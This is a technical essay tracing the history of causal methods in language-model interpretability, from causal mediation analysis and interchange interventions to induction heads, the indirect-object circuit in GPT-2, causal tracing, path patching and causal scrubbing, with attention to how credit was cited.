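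### Subject–verb agreement in 2021

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied causal mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement, using prompts like "The key to the cabinets". Three of the gender-bias researchers also worked on this study. The edit changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and the measure is the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. The researchers used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and tested GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet.

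When the verb came directly after the subject, total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. These were much larger than the gender effects, as one would expect, because training rewards correct grammar. Larger models didn't have larger effects. An adverb between the subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire", increased the effect, while a phrase with another noun reduced it.

Finlayson and colleagues then swapped the activations of single neurons and averaged the indirect effects of the strongest 5% in each layer. They saw two patterns in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL. If the verb came directly after the subject, the effects kept growing toward the last layer. If even one word came between them, the effects peaked in the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the last layer. XLNet showed only the second pattern. The researchers inferred that GPT-2 and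 Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement.

There may be a simpler explanation if they swapped neurons at the subject's position, as Vig and colleagues had done at the profession's position. GPT-2 predicts an adjacent verb from the subject's position, so a swap in the last layer there directly affects the prediction. When a word comes between them, GPT-2 predicts the verb from a later position and does not use the subject's last-layer state, so the swap must have no effect, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet computes its prediction at the position of the missing word, so one would expect it to show the second pattern every time.

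The study also compared which neurons had the strongest effects for each structure. In GPT-2 Medium, structures with similar grammar shared more of these neurons. The reported match with the researchers' expectations is somewhat inflated, because they presented the layer with the closest match for each model. Attention heads gave no consistent results. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) cites the study as an early causal test of shared mechanisms, and says there is still little research on which attention heads different constructions share.

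### Swapping values to test an algorithm

An indirect effect measures how much a component matters but does not show what it represents. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used swaps to test a specific claim about what a component represents in the other April 2020 paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They called the swap an interchange intervention.

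A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues explained the three-step method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), using a network that adds three numbers.

1. Write down an algorithm the network might follow. Here it first computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$.
2. Choose a location $L$ in the network that might hold $S$.
3. Swap the value at $L$ between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

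Take the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing $S$ in the first calculation with its value from the second gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the network, one runs (1, 2, 3) but inserts the activations that (4, 5, 6) produced at $L$. If $L$ holds $x + y$ and the network uses it, the output will change from 6 to 12. In general, for an algorithm $C$, a network $N$ and any two inputs $a$ and $a'$, the test is

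$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where the superscript means that the value at $S$ or $L$ comes from the run on $a'$. If this holds for all pairs of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the part that carries $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It is a simpler description that correctly predicts what the network does on normal inputs and also what it does after a swap.

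The same paper describes a small network that shows why a probe can't replace this test. The network has three hidden units, which compute $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$, but the output copies only the second. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers $x + y$ perfectly. But replacing that unit's value with 9, its value for the input (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6, which shows that the network doesn't use the information the probe recovers.

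### Entailment and negation in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They made 2,678 sentence pairs in which a single noun changes to a broader or narrower one. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without "not", the second sentence entails the first.

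A BERT model trained on a standard inference data set correctly classified 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it was evidently ignoring "not". After further training on some of the negated pairs, it correctly classified 90.0% of negated pairs with new nouns.

The question was whether the model had learned the rule, a short algorithm with one internal variable, *lexrel*, which records which of the two nouns is broader. The algorithm reverses *lexrel* if the sentences contain "not", then gives the answer.

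Suppose BERT is processing the pair about plants and flowers, and we insert a state from "The pug is asleep" and "The dog is asleep". Both pairs are entailments, but the premise has the broader noun in the plant and flower pair and the narrower noun in the pug and dog pair. If the inserted state carries *lexrel*, the "not" in the plant and flower pair will reverse the new value and BERT's answer will change to "neutral". If the state carries only the final answer, BERT's answer will stay the same, because both pairs were "entailment". A well-chosen pair can thus separate two hypotheses that would be hard to tell apart from BERT's ordinary outputs.

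They considered 36 locations, three in each of BERT's 12 layers: the changed noun in the first sentence, the changed noun in the second, and a special token that BERT uses for classification. Probes could decode *lexrel* at 34 of them, so probing did little to narrow the search. Testing every pair of examples at every location would have taken hundreds of millions of swaps, so they tested a sample of pairs at each location and chose the most promising one, layer 3 at the noun in the second sentence. There they made about seven million swaps, one for each ordered pair of examples.

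The algorithm didn't predict all the results, so they looked for subsets of examples within which every swap worked. The largest they found had 98 examples, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had changed the answer at random, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below one in 100 million.

This rules out chance, which was never a likely explanation. Even the largest subset contains less than 4% of the data, and its examples use only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns, so BERT may have learned something that works for a family of related words instead of a general rule. But the search was incomplete and covered only one location, so larger subsets may exist. The claim in the paper's title that the models "partially" embed the theory is about right.

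### A larger algorithm

Geiger, Lu and colleagues moved on to harder sentences with words like "every" and "no". For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct algorithm is a tree that compares the nouns and adjectives, then whole noun phrases, then larger phrases, and finally the sentences. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, and an LSTM got 46.3%.

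They tested one node of the tree at a time, with a million ordered pairs of examples per location. For almost every node, they found a location in BERT where the swaps had the predicted effect on a sizeable subset of examples. The subsets for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between the two object phrases nearly everywhere in BERT, but the swaps worked at only a few locations.

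These results have two limitations. First, evidence for each node separately doesn't show that BERT computes the whole tree in order. Second, BERT's training included examples labelled with the correct relation for every pair of smaller phrases, and without these examples its accuracy fell to 54.5%. Because BERT had learned to output these relations, finding them inside it is less surprising than it would be in a model trained only on whole sentences.

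The group soon extended the method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to pass the swap test, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) turns the idea into a general theory.

### The same swap for different purposes

| | Causal mediation | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Insert a value from another run | Insert a value from another run |
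| Pairs of inputs | A prompt and an edited version of it | Any two examples |
| What they swapped | Neurons or attention weights | The whole hidden state at one token and layer |
| Needed in advance | A measure of the output | An algorithm with named variables |
| Result | The size of the change | Whether the change matches the prediction |

Another toy network by Geiger and colleagues shows why the last row matters. It adds four numbers, with one unit for the sum of the first two and another for the sum of the last two. For (3, 4, 5, 2), each unit holds 7 and contributes 7 to the output of 14, so a score for how much each unit contributes is the same for both. Replacing the first unit's value with its value from (1, 1, 8, 8) changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while doing the same for the second unit changes it to 7 + 16 = 23. Each result matches only one hypothesis about which sum the unit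 holds.

Mediation analysis could also distinguish the units if the researcher edited only the first number and saw that the effect passed through just one unit. In that case, the choice of edit takes the place of an explicit hypothesis. Changing "nurse" to "man" likewise assumes in advance that gender is the property to look for. Geiger and colleagues instead had to state their assumption as an algorithm, which could then turn out to be wrong.

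Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite the gender-bias study, and the 2021 paper from Geiger's group names it and *Amnesic Probing* as the only other general methods based on changing a network's internal states. Some later mechanistic work also acknowledges these earlier methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes activation patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, credits Vig and colleagues, and lists the papers by Geiger's and Finlayson's groups among similar methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as different names for the same calculation. The swap is the same, but this description leaves out the algorithm that an interchange intervention is meant to test.

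## 2021 to 2026: From single attention heads to circuits

The 2019 studies of attention heads left open how heads work together. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied this question in transformers simple enough to analyse from their weights. These models had at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, so attention heads were the only components between the embedding and the unembedding.

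### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values with three weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and its output with a fourth, $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues multiplied these matrices together in pairs. Leaving aside scaling, the score for how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, and the vector $\Delta_i$ that the head adds at position $i$, are

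$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, h_j \qquad \Delta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, h_j$$

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ the QK circuit and the product $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. The two share no weights, so researchers can study one while holding the other fixed. An attention map shows only the QK circuit's output.

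In a one-layer model, each circuit can be written as a table over the vocabulary. One gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other gives each attended token's effect on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries often make sense. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely.

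The split also predicts mistakes. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table can represent a combination of three words. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

Most heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. Ten of the 12 heads did this, according to an approximate test based on the eigenvalues of the OV table.

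### How one head feeds another

With two layers, a head in the second layer reads hidden states that heads in the first layer have already changed. The earlier head can affect the later one in three ways:

- through its queries, which changes what the later head matches against (Q-composition)
- through its keys, which changes which positions match (K-composition)
- through its values, which changes what the later head copies (V-composition)

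V-composition makes two heads act like one additional head. For instance, if a head in each of two layers attends to the previous token, the pair can carry information forward two positions. Elhage and colleagues called such pairs virtual attention heads, but found that these heads contributed little in the two-layer model they studied.

The most important connection in that model was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. It seemed to be the only one until the team found a software bug. They published a corrected diagram in which two of the second-layer heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

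### An induction head step by step

The second-layer heads were induction heads, which continue a pattern of the form A B … A by predicting B. For example, if we treat each word as one token, an induction head predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs Dursley smiled at Mrs".

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Matches the query "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | No |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | Yes |
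| 3 | smiled | Dursley | No |
| 4 | at | smiled | No |
| 5 | Mrs | at | No |

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It adds a record of the preceding token to the hidden state, as in the third column.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes a query from "Mrs". It computes its keys from the records in the third column, so the best match is position 2.
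3. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and copies that token's identity to position 5, which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next word.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at position 2 would contain information about "Dursley" but nothing about the word before it.

The rule doesn't depend on which words A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random token sequences repeated three times, where knowledge of common phrases doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights were also consistent with the explanation. In every induction head they found, the eigenvalues showed strong copying and strong matching between the current token and the recorded one.

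Vig and Belinkov had described this attention pattern in 2019, in a GPT-2 head that focused on words in repeated phrases. Elhage and colleagues extended that observation by explaining how such a head finds its target, adding the random-token test, and identifying the role of the previous-token head. That role is the most original finding, because the induction head's own attention map does not show it.

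Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the explanation on other two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention weights with idealised ones. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing that head. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added about 10 percentage points. The A B … A rule therefore summarises an induction head well, but it leaves out part of what the head does.

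### Evidence from small and large models

Language models predict words better late in a text than early on, because they can use what came before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, calls this in-context learning and proposes that induction heads produce most of it in models of every size. The paper measures it as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token and its loss on the 500th. This definition is broader than the usual one, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.

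Olsson et al. (2022) tracked 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats in a short period early in training, and induction heads appeared during the same period. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

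The change is visible in individual predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the transition, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, as expected if induction heads were promoting "Dursley".

This timing is only correlational evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let each key include information from the previous position. One layer should then be enough to form an induction head, and one-layer models did show the transition. Two-layer models went through it earlier than they had without the change.

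They also removed heads one at a time from trained models while keeping the attention patterns of the other heads fixed. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The table shows how strong they judged the evidence to be that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Models | Saved stages of training | Heads removed? | Evidence |
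|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 layers, attention only | 200 | Yes | Strong, causal |
| 1 to 6 layers, with feed-forward layers | 200 | Yes | Medium, causal |
| 4 to 40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 14 or 15 | No | Medium, correlational |

The case is therefore weakest for large models, which are the ones people use. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of heads might form at the same time and account for much of the in-context learning in a large model. Because so few training checkpoints were saved, a coincidence in timing is also weaker evidence.

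Their measure of in-context learning also has problems. After the transition, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are much better at learning tasks from examples. In small models, removing most of the other heads increased it. The measure is a difference between two losses, so damage to ordinary prediction can make in-context learning look better.

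One head in the 40-layer model attended to the corresponding next word in an English sentence while the model processed its French or German translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. Both heads met the strict definition of an induction head, which requires copying random repeated sequences. This suggests that a head can match similar meanings by the same method it uses for identical tokens, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

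### Induction heads in later research

Researchers have since run removal experiments on larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of setting the output of every induction head to zero in three models as they learned patterns in invented token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This causal test had been missing for models of this size, although the task was artificial and zeroing so many heads at once is a drastic change.

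*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial theory of how the heads form. It proves that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task changes the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments, just three of these accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until it appeared grew with the square of the context length.

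Induction heads are easy to find with a standard test, which measures how much attention a head pays to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* gives the results for every head in about 40 open models. But the test detects only literal matches. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, reports that early-layer induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, so the test can miss some of the more abstract behaviour.

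Models also have more induction heads than one would expect if they all did the same thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) suggests one reason is that some heads respond to short matching sequences and others only to longer ones. The term "induction head" increasingly refers to a family of related behaviours.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

In the two-layer model, one previous-token head and an induction head were enough to explain a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary pretrained model with 144 heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, which a simple rule could find by choosing the name that appears only once.

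GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. It probably uses a stricter measure, which requires "Mary" to have a higher probability than every other token, not just "John".

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They identified the heads that directly affected the choice of name, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on, using a form of activation patching that isolates one connection at a time. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

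| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the final "to", where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
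| Name movers | 3 | Attend from "to" to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly do the name movers' job if those heads are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The induction heads in this circuit mainly indicate where "John" appeared earlier, whereas an ordinary induction head at the second "John" would promote "went", the word that followed the first "John".

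Wang and colleagues tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Without this change, the logit of "Mary" was on average 3.55 higher than that of "John". Reversing the information about which position held the repeated name changed the difference to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit on average. Reversing the information about which name was repeated only lowered the difference to 1.77. The heads pass on both kinds of information, but position has a larger effect.

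To test whether the name movers copy names, they multiplied the hidden state of a name by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For the name movers, the name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test combines Elhage and colleagues' split with the idea behind the logit lens.

They also checked the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Those sentences have the same grammar but no obvious right answer, so the averages preserve general information about the sentence and remove the information needed for the task. The circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference.

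That score doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or negative name movers, scored about as well or better. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether both got worse to the same extent. They did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, but a search for the worst cases found selections of heads for which the results differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. The full model must have had ways of doing the task that were not in the circuit.

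The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Removing just one of them usually did little harm, but removing all except the first made the model unable to do the task.

Still, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model avoids names that appear twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John instead lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

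Olsson and colleagues had seen signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 use Q-composition, where an earlier head supplies the position of the previous copy and the induction head attends one position further on. Wang and colleagues found no heads that significantly affected the induction heads' queries in this task. The induction heads' keys instead relied on information from previous-token heads, as in the two-layer model.

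### Backup heads and earlier findings of redundancy

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads in the later layers took over. They classed eight of these heads as backups, using an arbitrary cut-off. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the removal, and the other four had more varied attention patterns.

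Michel and colleagues' pruning results had already implied in 2019 that heads can substitute for each other. Part of Wang and colleagues' result repeats this finding, and they cite the 2019 paper for redundancy. They extended it by identifying which heads act as substitutes in a particular task.

Wang and colleagues also found that some heads changed what they did as soon as the name movers were removed, which the 2019 experiments had not shown. Both negative name movers opposed the right answer less, and one began to support it. In the pruning experiments by Voita and colleagues, roles had also moved between heads, but only while the model continued training, whereas the weights of GPT-2 small stayed the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout is the cause, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that have substitutes for those parts,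 but they did not test this.

Backup heads make removal experiments harder to interpret. In the intact model, the name movers contribute more directly to the right answer than any other heads, but someone who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter.

### Resting positions and attention sinks

Elhage and colleagues noticed that an induction head attends to the first token when the current token has not appeared earlier. They describe this as a resting position. The first token's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. To avoid mistaking a high attention weight on that token for an important one, they multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, and noted that Goro Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the same correction.

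Work on attention sinks, the tokens a head attends to when its function doesn't apply, largely repeats what Clark and colleagues found in 2019 for BERT's separator tokens and Vig found for GPT-2's first token. The induction head is a clear example of a head that does this, because its function is known well enough to say when it doesn't apply. The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere. Attending to a sink does little harm because the sink's value vector is small.

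### Single-head roles and circuit roles

Some classes of attention head in the indirect-object circuit have clear predecessors, though their place in a larger computation is new. Previous-token heads are one kind of positional head, which Voita and colleagues described in translation models. Olsson and colleagues call it widely accepted that such heads form in many transformers, citing Voita and colleagues and Clark and colleagues. Duplicate-token heads resemble the heads that Kovaleva and colleagues found attending to words shared by two sentences.

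The S-inhibition heads have no counterpart in the 2019 typologies. They make the model less likely to predict "John" by changing where other heads attend. Their attention maps might suggest the opposite, because they attend from "to" to the second "John". Researchers can discover such a role only by tracing connections between heads. The negative name movers are similarly hard to recognise from attention alone, because they attend to names just as the name movers do and differ in what they write.

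The main difficulty with naming heads remained in circuit research. A label such as "name mover" describes only what a head does in one task, as "object head" did in 2019. Wang and colleagues studied only sentences built from 15 templates and their variants, and a head may do something else in other text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles.

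### Which 2019 studies the circuit papers cite

Elhage and colleagues say that their work "follows the lead of several previous papers" on attention heads. They trace this research back to visualisations by Llion Jones and mention later studies of heads and grammar. Olsson and colleagues refer readers to that discussion and list papers by Jones, Vig, Voita, Clark and Htut and their colleagues as examples. The table compares their reference list with the one in the November 2022 version of Wang and colleagues' paper.

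| Earlier study | Olsson and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Cited | Not cited |
| Clark and colleagues | Cited | Not cited |
| Htut and colleagues | Cited | Not cited |
| Vig, on a visualisation tool | Cited | Not cited |
| Michel and colleagues | Not cited | Cited |
| Jain and Wallace | Not cited | Cited |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Not cited | Not cited |
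| Vig and Belinkov | Not cited | Not cited |

The omission of Vig and Belinkov matters most, because their paper gives the closest earlier description of an induction head's attention. Olsson and colleagues knew Vig's visualisation work from the same year, but that doesn't show they had read this paper. A reader couldn't trace induction heads back to the 2019 observation in GPT-2 through either list.

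Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace for the warning that explanations can mislead, and they credit Vig's 2020 study of gender bias with bringing causal mediation analysis to language models. They cite the two Anthropic papers for induction heads. A reader has to look in the reference list of Olsson and colleagues to find the studies by Voita and Clark, which first described previous-token heads.

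## 2022 to 2026: Causal tracing, activation patching and their relatives

In February 2022, a paper on factual knowledge in GPT models introduced a version of the 2020 swap experiments and called it causal tracing. Mechanistic interpretability researchers soon used the general procedure under the name activation patching. An influential guide credited the procedure to the 2022 paper, which had itself credited the NLP work on gender bias.

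### Looking for facts with three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model stores facts. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran the model three times on each prompt like this.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
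2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but set one hidden state, at one token and layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

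Hidden states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The strong effect at the subject was new. In GPT-2, each hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the one at "Needle" contains nothing about "is in downtown", yet restoring it often brought back the right answer.

To find which parts of the layers were responsible, they restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and 1.6 for attention layers. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

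The restoration results alone don't show that the model looks up the fact at the restored state. The noise destroys information about the subject, so restoring a state that identifies it as the Space Needle would help even if the model retrieved "Seattle" somewhere else. The averages also obscure exceptions such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive states were at "Windows" rather than at the last word.

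Meng and colleagues had a further argument, which was that they could change a fact by editing one feed-forward layer. They treated the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$. To store a new value $v_*$ for the subject's key $k_*$, they replaced $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and $C$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new, false answer for 96.4% of rephrased prompts and still preferred the true answer for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% and 40.4%.

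The edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing results. The two sets of results match on average, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and found that tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. A successful edit shows that a layer can be made to produce a fact, but not that the fact was there before the edit.

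### Causal tracing beside the gender-bias study

| | Vig and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Another word, "man" for "nurse" | Noise on the subject's embeddings |
| Run that receives the swap | The original prompt | The noisy prompt |
| Where the inserted value comes from | The edited prompt | The clean prompt |
| What they swapped | Neurons or attention weights | A hidden state, or the outputs of ten layers |
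| What stays fixed | The prompt | The prompt and the noise |
| What they measured | Relative change in the ratio of two probabilities | Change in the probability of the right answer |

In both experiments, the researchers keep the input fixed, replace one internal value with its value from another run, and recompute everything after it. Causal tracing therefore measures an indirect effect in the 2020 sense. The noisy prompt corresponds to "The nurse said that", and the clean prompt corresponds to "The man said that".

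Meng and colleagues describe their contribution as paired interventions that measure the indirect effects of individual hidden states. Intervening on hidden states was new relative to the gender-bias study, but Geiger, Richardson and Potts had already swapped whole hidden states between two runs of BERT in 2020, across 12 layers and three positions. Meng and colleagues added the use of noise, a map of effects over every layer and token, and the application to facts.

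Noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second, matching sentence. But a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the model processes an input it never saw in training. The size of the noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the embeddings; with only one, the total effect was too small to divide among components. Other kinds of large noise gave similar maps.

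### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching generalizes causal tracing by letting the researcher choose any two prompts, any component and any measure of the output. *PatchLens* uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting a hidden state from the first prompt makes the model complete the second with "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state was enough to change the answer.

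The swap can go in either direction. In denoising, as in causal tracing, one starts from the corrupted run and restores a component. In noising, one starts from the clean run and gives a component its corrupted value. If $Y(x, z)$ is the output when the model reads input $x$ and the component takes its value from input $z$, with $c$ for clean and $r$ for corrupted, the two effects are

$$\text{denoising} = Y(r, c) - Y(r, r) \qquad \text{noising} = Y(c, c) - Y(c, r)$$

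These can differ a great deal, although papers often report just one of them as the component's importance.

Neither shows how a component's effect reaches the output. Suppose component A is 1 on the original prompt and 3 on another, component B computes 2A, and the output is A + B. The original output is 1 + 2 = 3. Patching A to 3 changes the output to 3 + 6 = 9, an effect of 6, but part of that effect passes through B.

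Path patching measures the effect of each path separately. If B stays frozen at its original value, patching A changes the output to 3 + 2 = 5, so the direct path accounts for 2. If only B receives the new value of A, the output is 1 + 6 = 7, so the path through B accounts for 4. The two effects sum to the total effect here because the toy model is linear.

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "path patching" in their study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. To measure how one attention head affects another, they save the activations on an original prompt and an altered one. They then rerun the original prompt, giving the first head its activation from the altered prompt and freezing all other heads at their original values. They record the input that the second head would receive and run the original prompt a final time, changing only that input. The feed-forward layers are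 not frozen, so a "direct" path between two heads may still pass through them.

Wang and colleagues say that path patching generalises the way Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl had formalised the idea of an effect along a chosen path in 2005. Meng and colleagues also used a version of this idea, citing Pearl. When they restored a hidden state while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token at their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect. This was their best evidence that the feed-forward layers mattered.

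### Causal scrubbing and a common theory

Activation and path patching help researchers find relevant components. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in a series of forum posts in December 2022, tests an explanation they already have. The explanation must specify which parts of the model matter and what each of them computes. Researchers then replace the activation of each relevant part with its value on another input for which the explanation predicts the same result, and give the irrelevant parts values from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

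The network that adds three numbers, which Geiger's group used to explain interchange interventions, is a useful example here too. Suppose the claim is that location $L$ holds $x + y$ and another location holds $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), one could take the value at $L$ from (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 is also 3, and the value at the other location from (7, 7, 3), because its third number is also 3. If the claim is right, the output should still be 6. If $L$ held only $x$ and the other location $y + z$, the output would be 0 + 10 = 10, and the claim would fail.

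Causal scrubbing inserts values that should be equivalent according to the explanation and checks that the output doesn't change, whereas an interchange intervention usually inserts a different value and checks that the output changes as predicted. Scrubbing also does this throughout the model at once, which yields a single score for the whole explanation. A high score isn't enough by itself. An explanation in which every part of the model depends on the entire input passes automatically, because no other input counts as equivalent to the original.

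Geiger and colleagues' 2023 general theory of causal abstraction covers all these methods. In its terms, an interchange intervention tests one variable of the proposed algorithm, and causal scrubbing tests whether values that the algorithm treats as equal are interchangeable in the network. If one component carries the whole effect of a change in the input, the matching algorithm has one intermediate step.

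This translation is useful because it shows how strong a claim each method supports. Causal tracing alone supports only the claim that some hidden state carries part of an effect. Explaining how the model computes an answer requires an algorithm that makes further predictions, and the theory doesn't supply one. The theory also came after most of the methods it describes, so it isn't evidence that their inventors borrowed from one another.

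### How the credit went missing

Meng and colleagues clearly acknowledge their closest predecessor, the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues. They name causal mediation analysis as their method, cite both versions of the study when introducing it, and write that the study had shown the setting to be "a natural case" for such an analysis. They also cite the 2021 study of subject–verb agreement and *Amnesic Probing*. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the gender-bias study, the agreement study and the causal tracing paper.

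A version of the paper from October 2022 or later cites nothing by Geiger's group, although that group had already swapped the same kind of hidden state using interchange intervention.

Wang and colleagues use the term "activation patching" without a citation, as if readers would know it. They cite Meng and colleagues and the 2021 paper by Geiger's group as examples of mechanistic interpretability in general, not as sources for the method.

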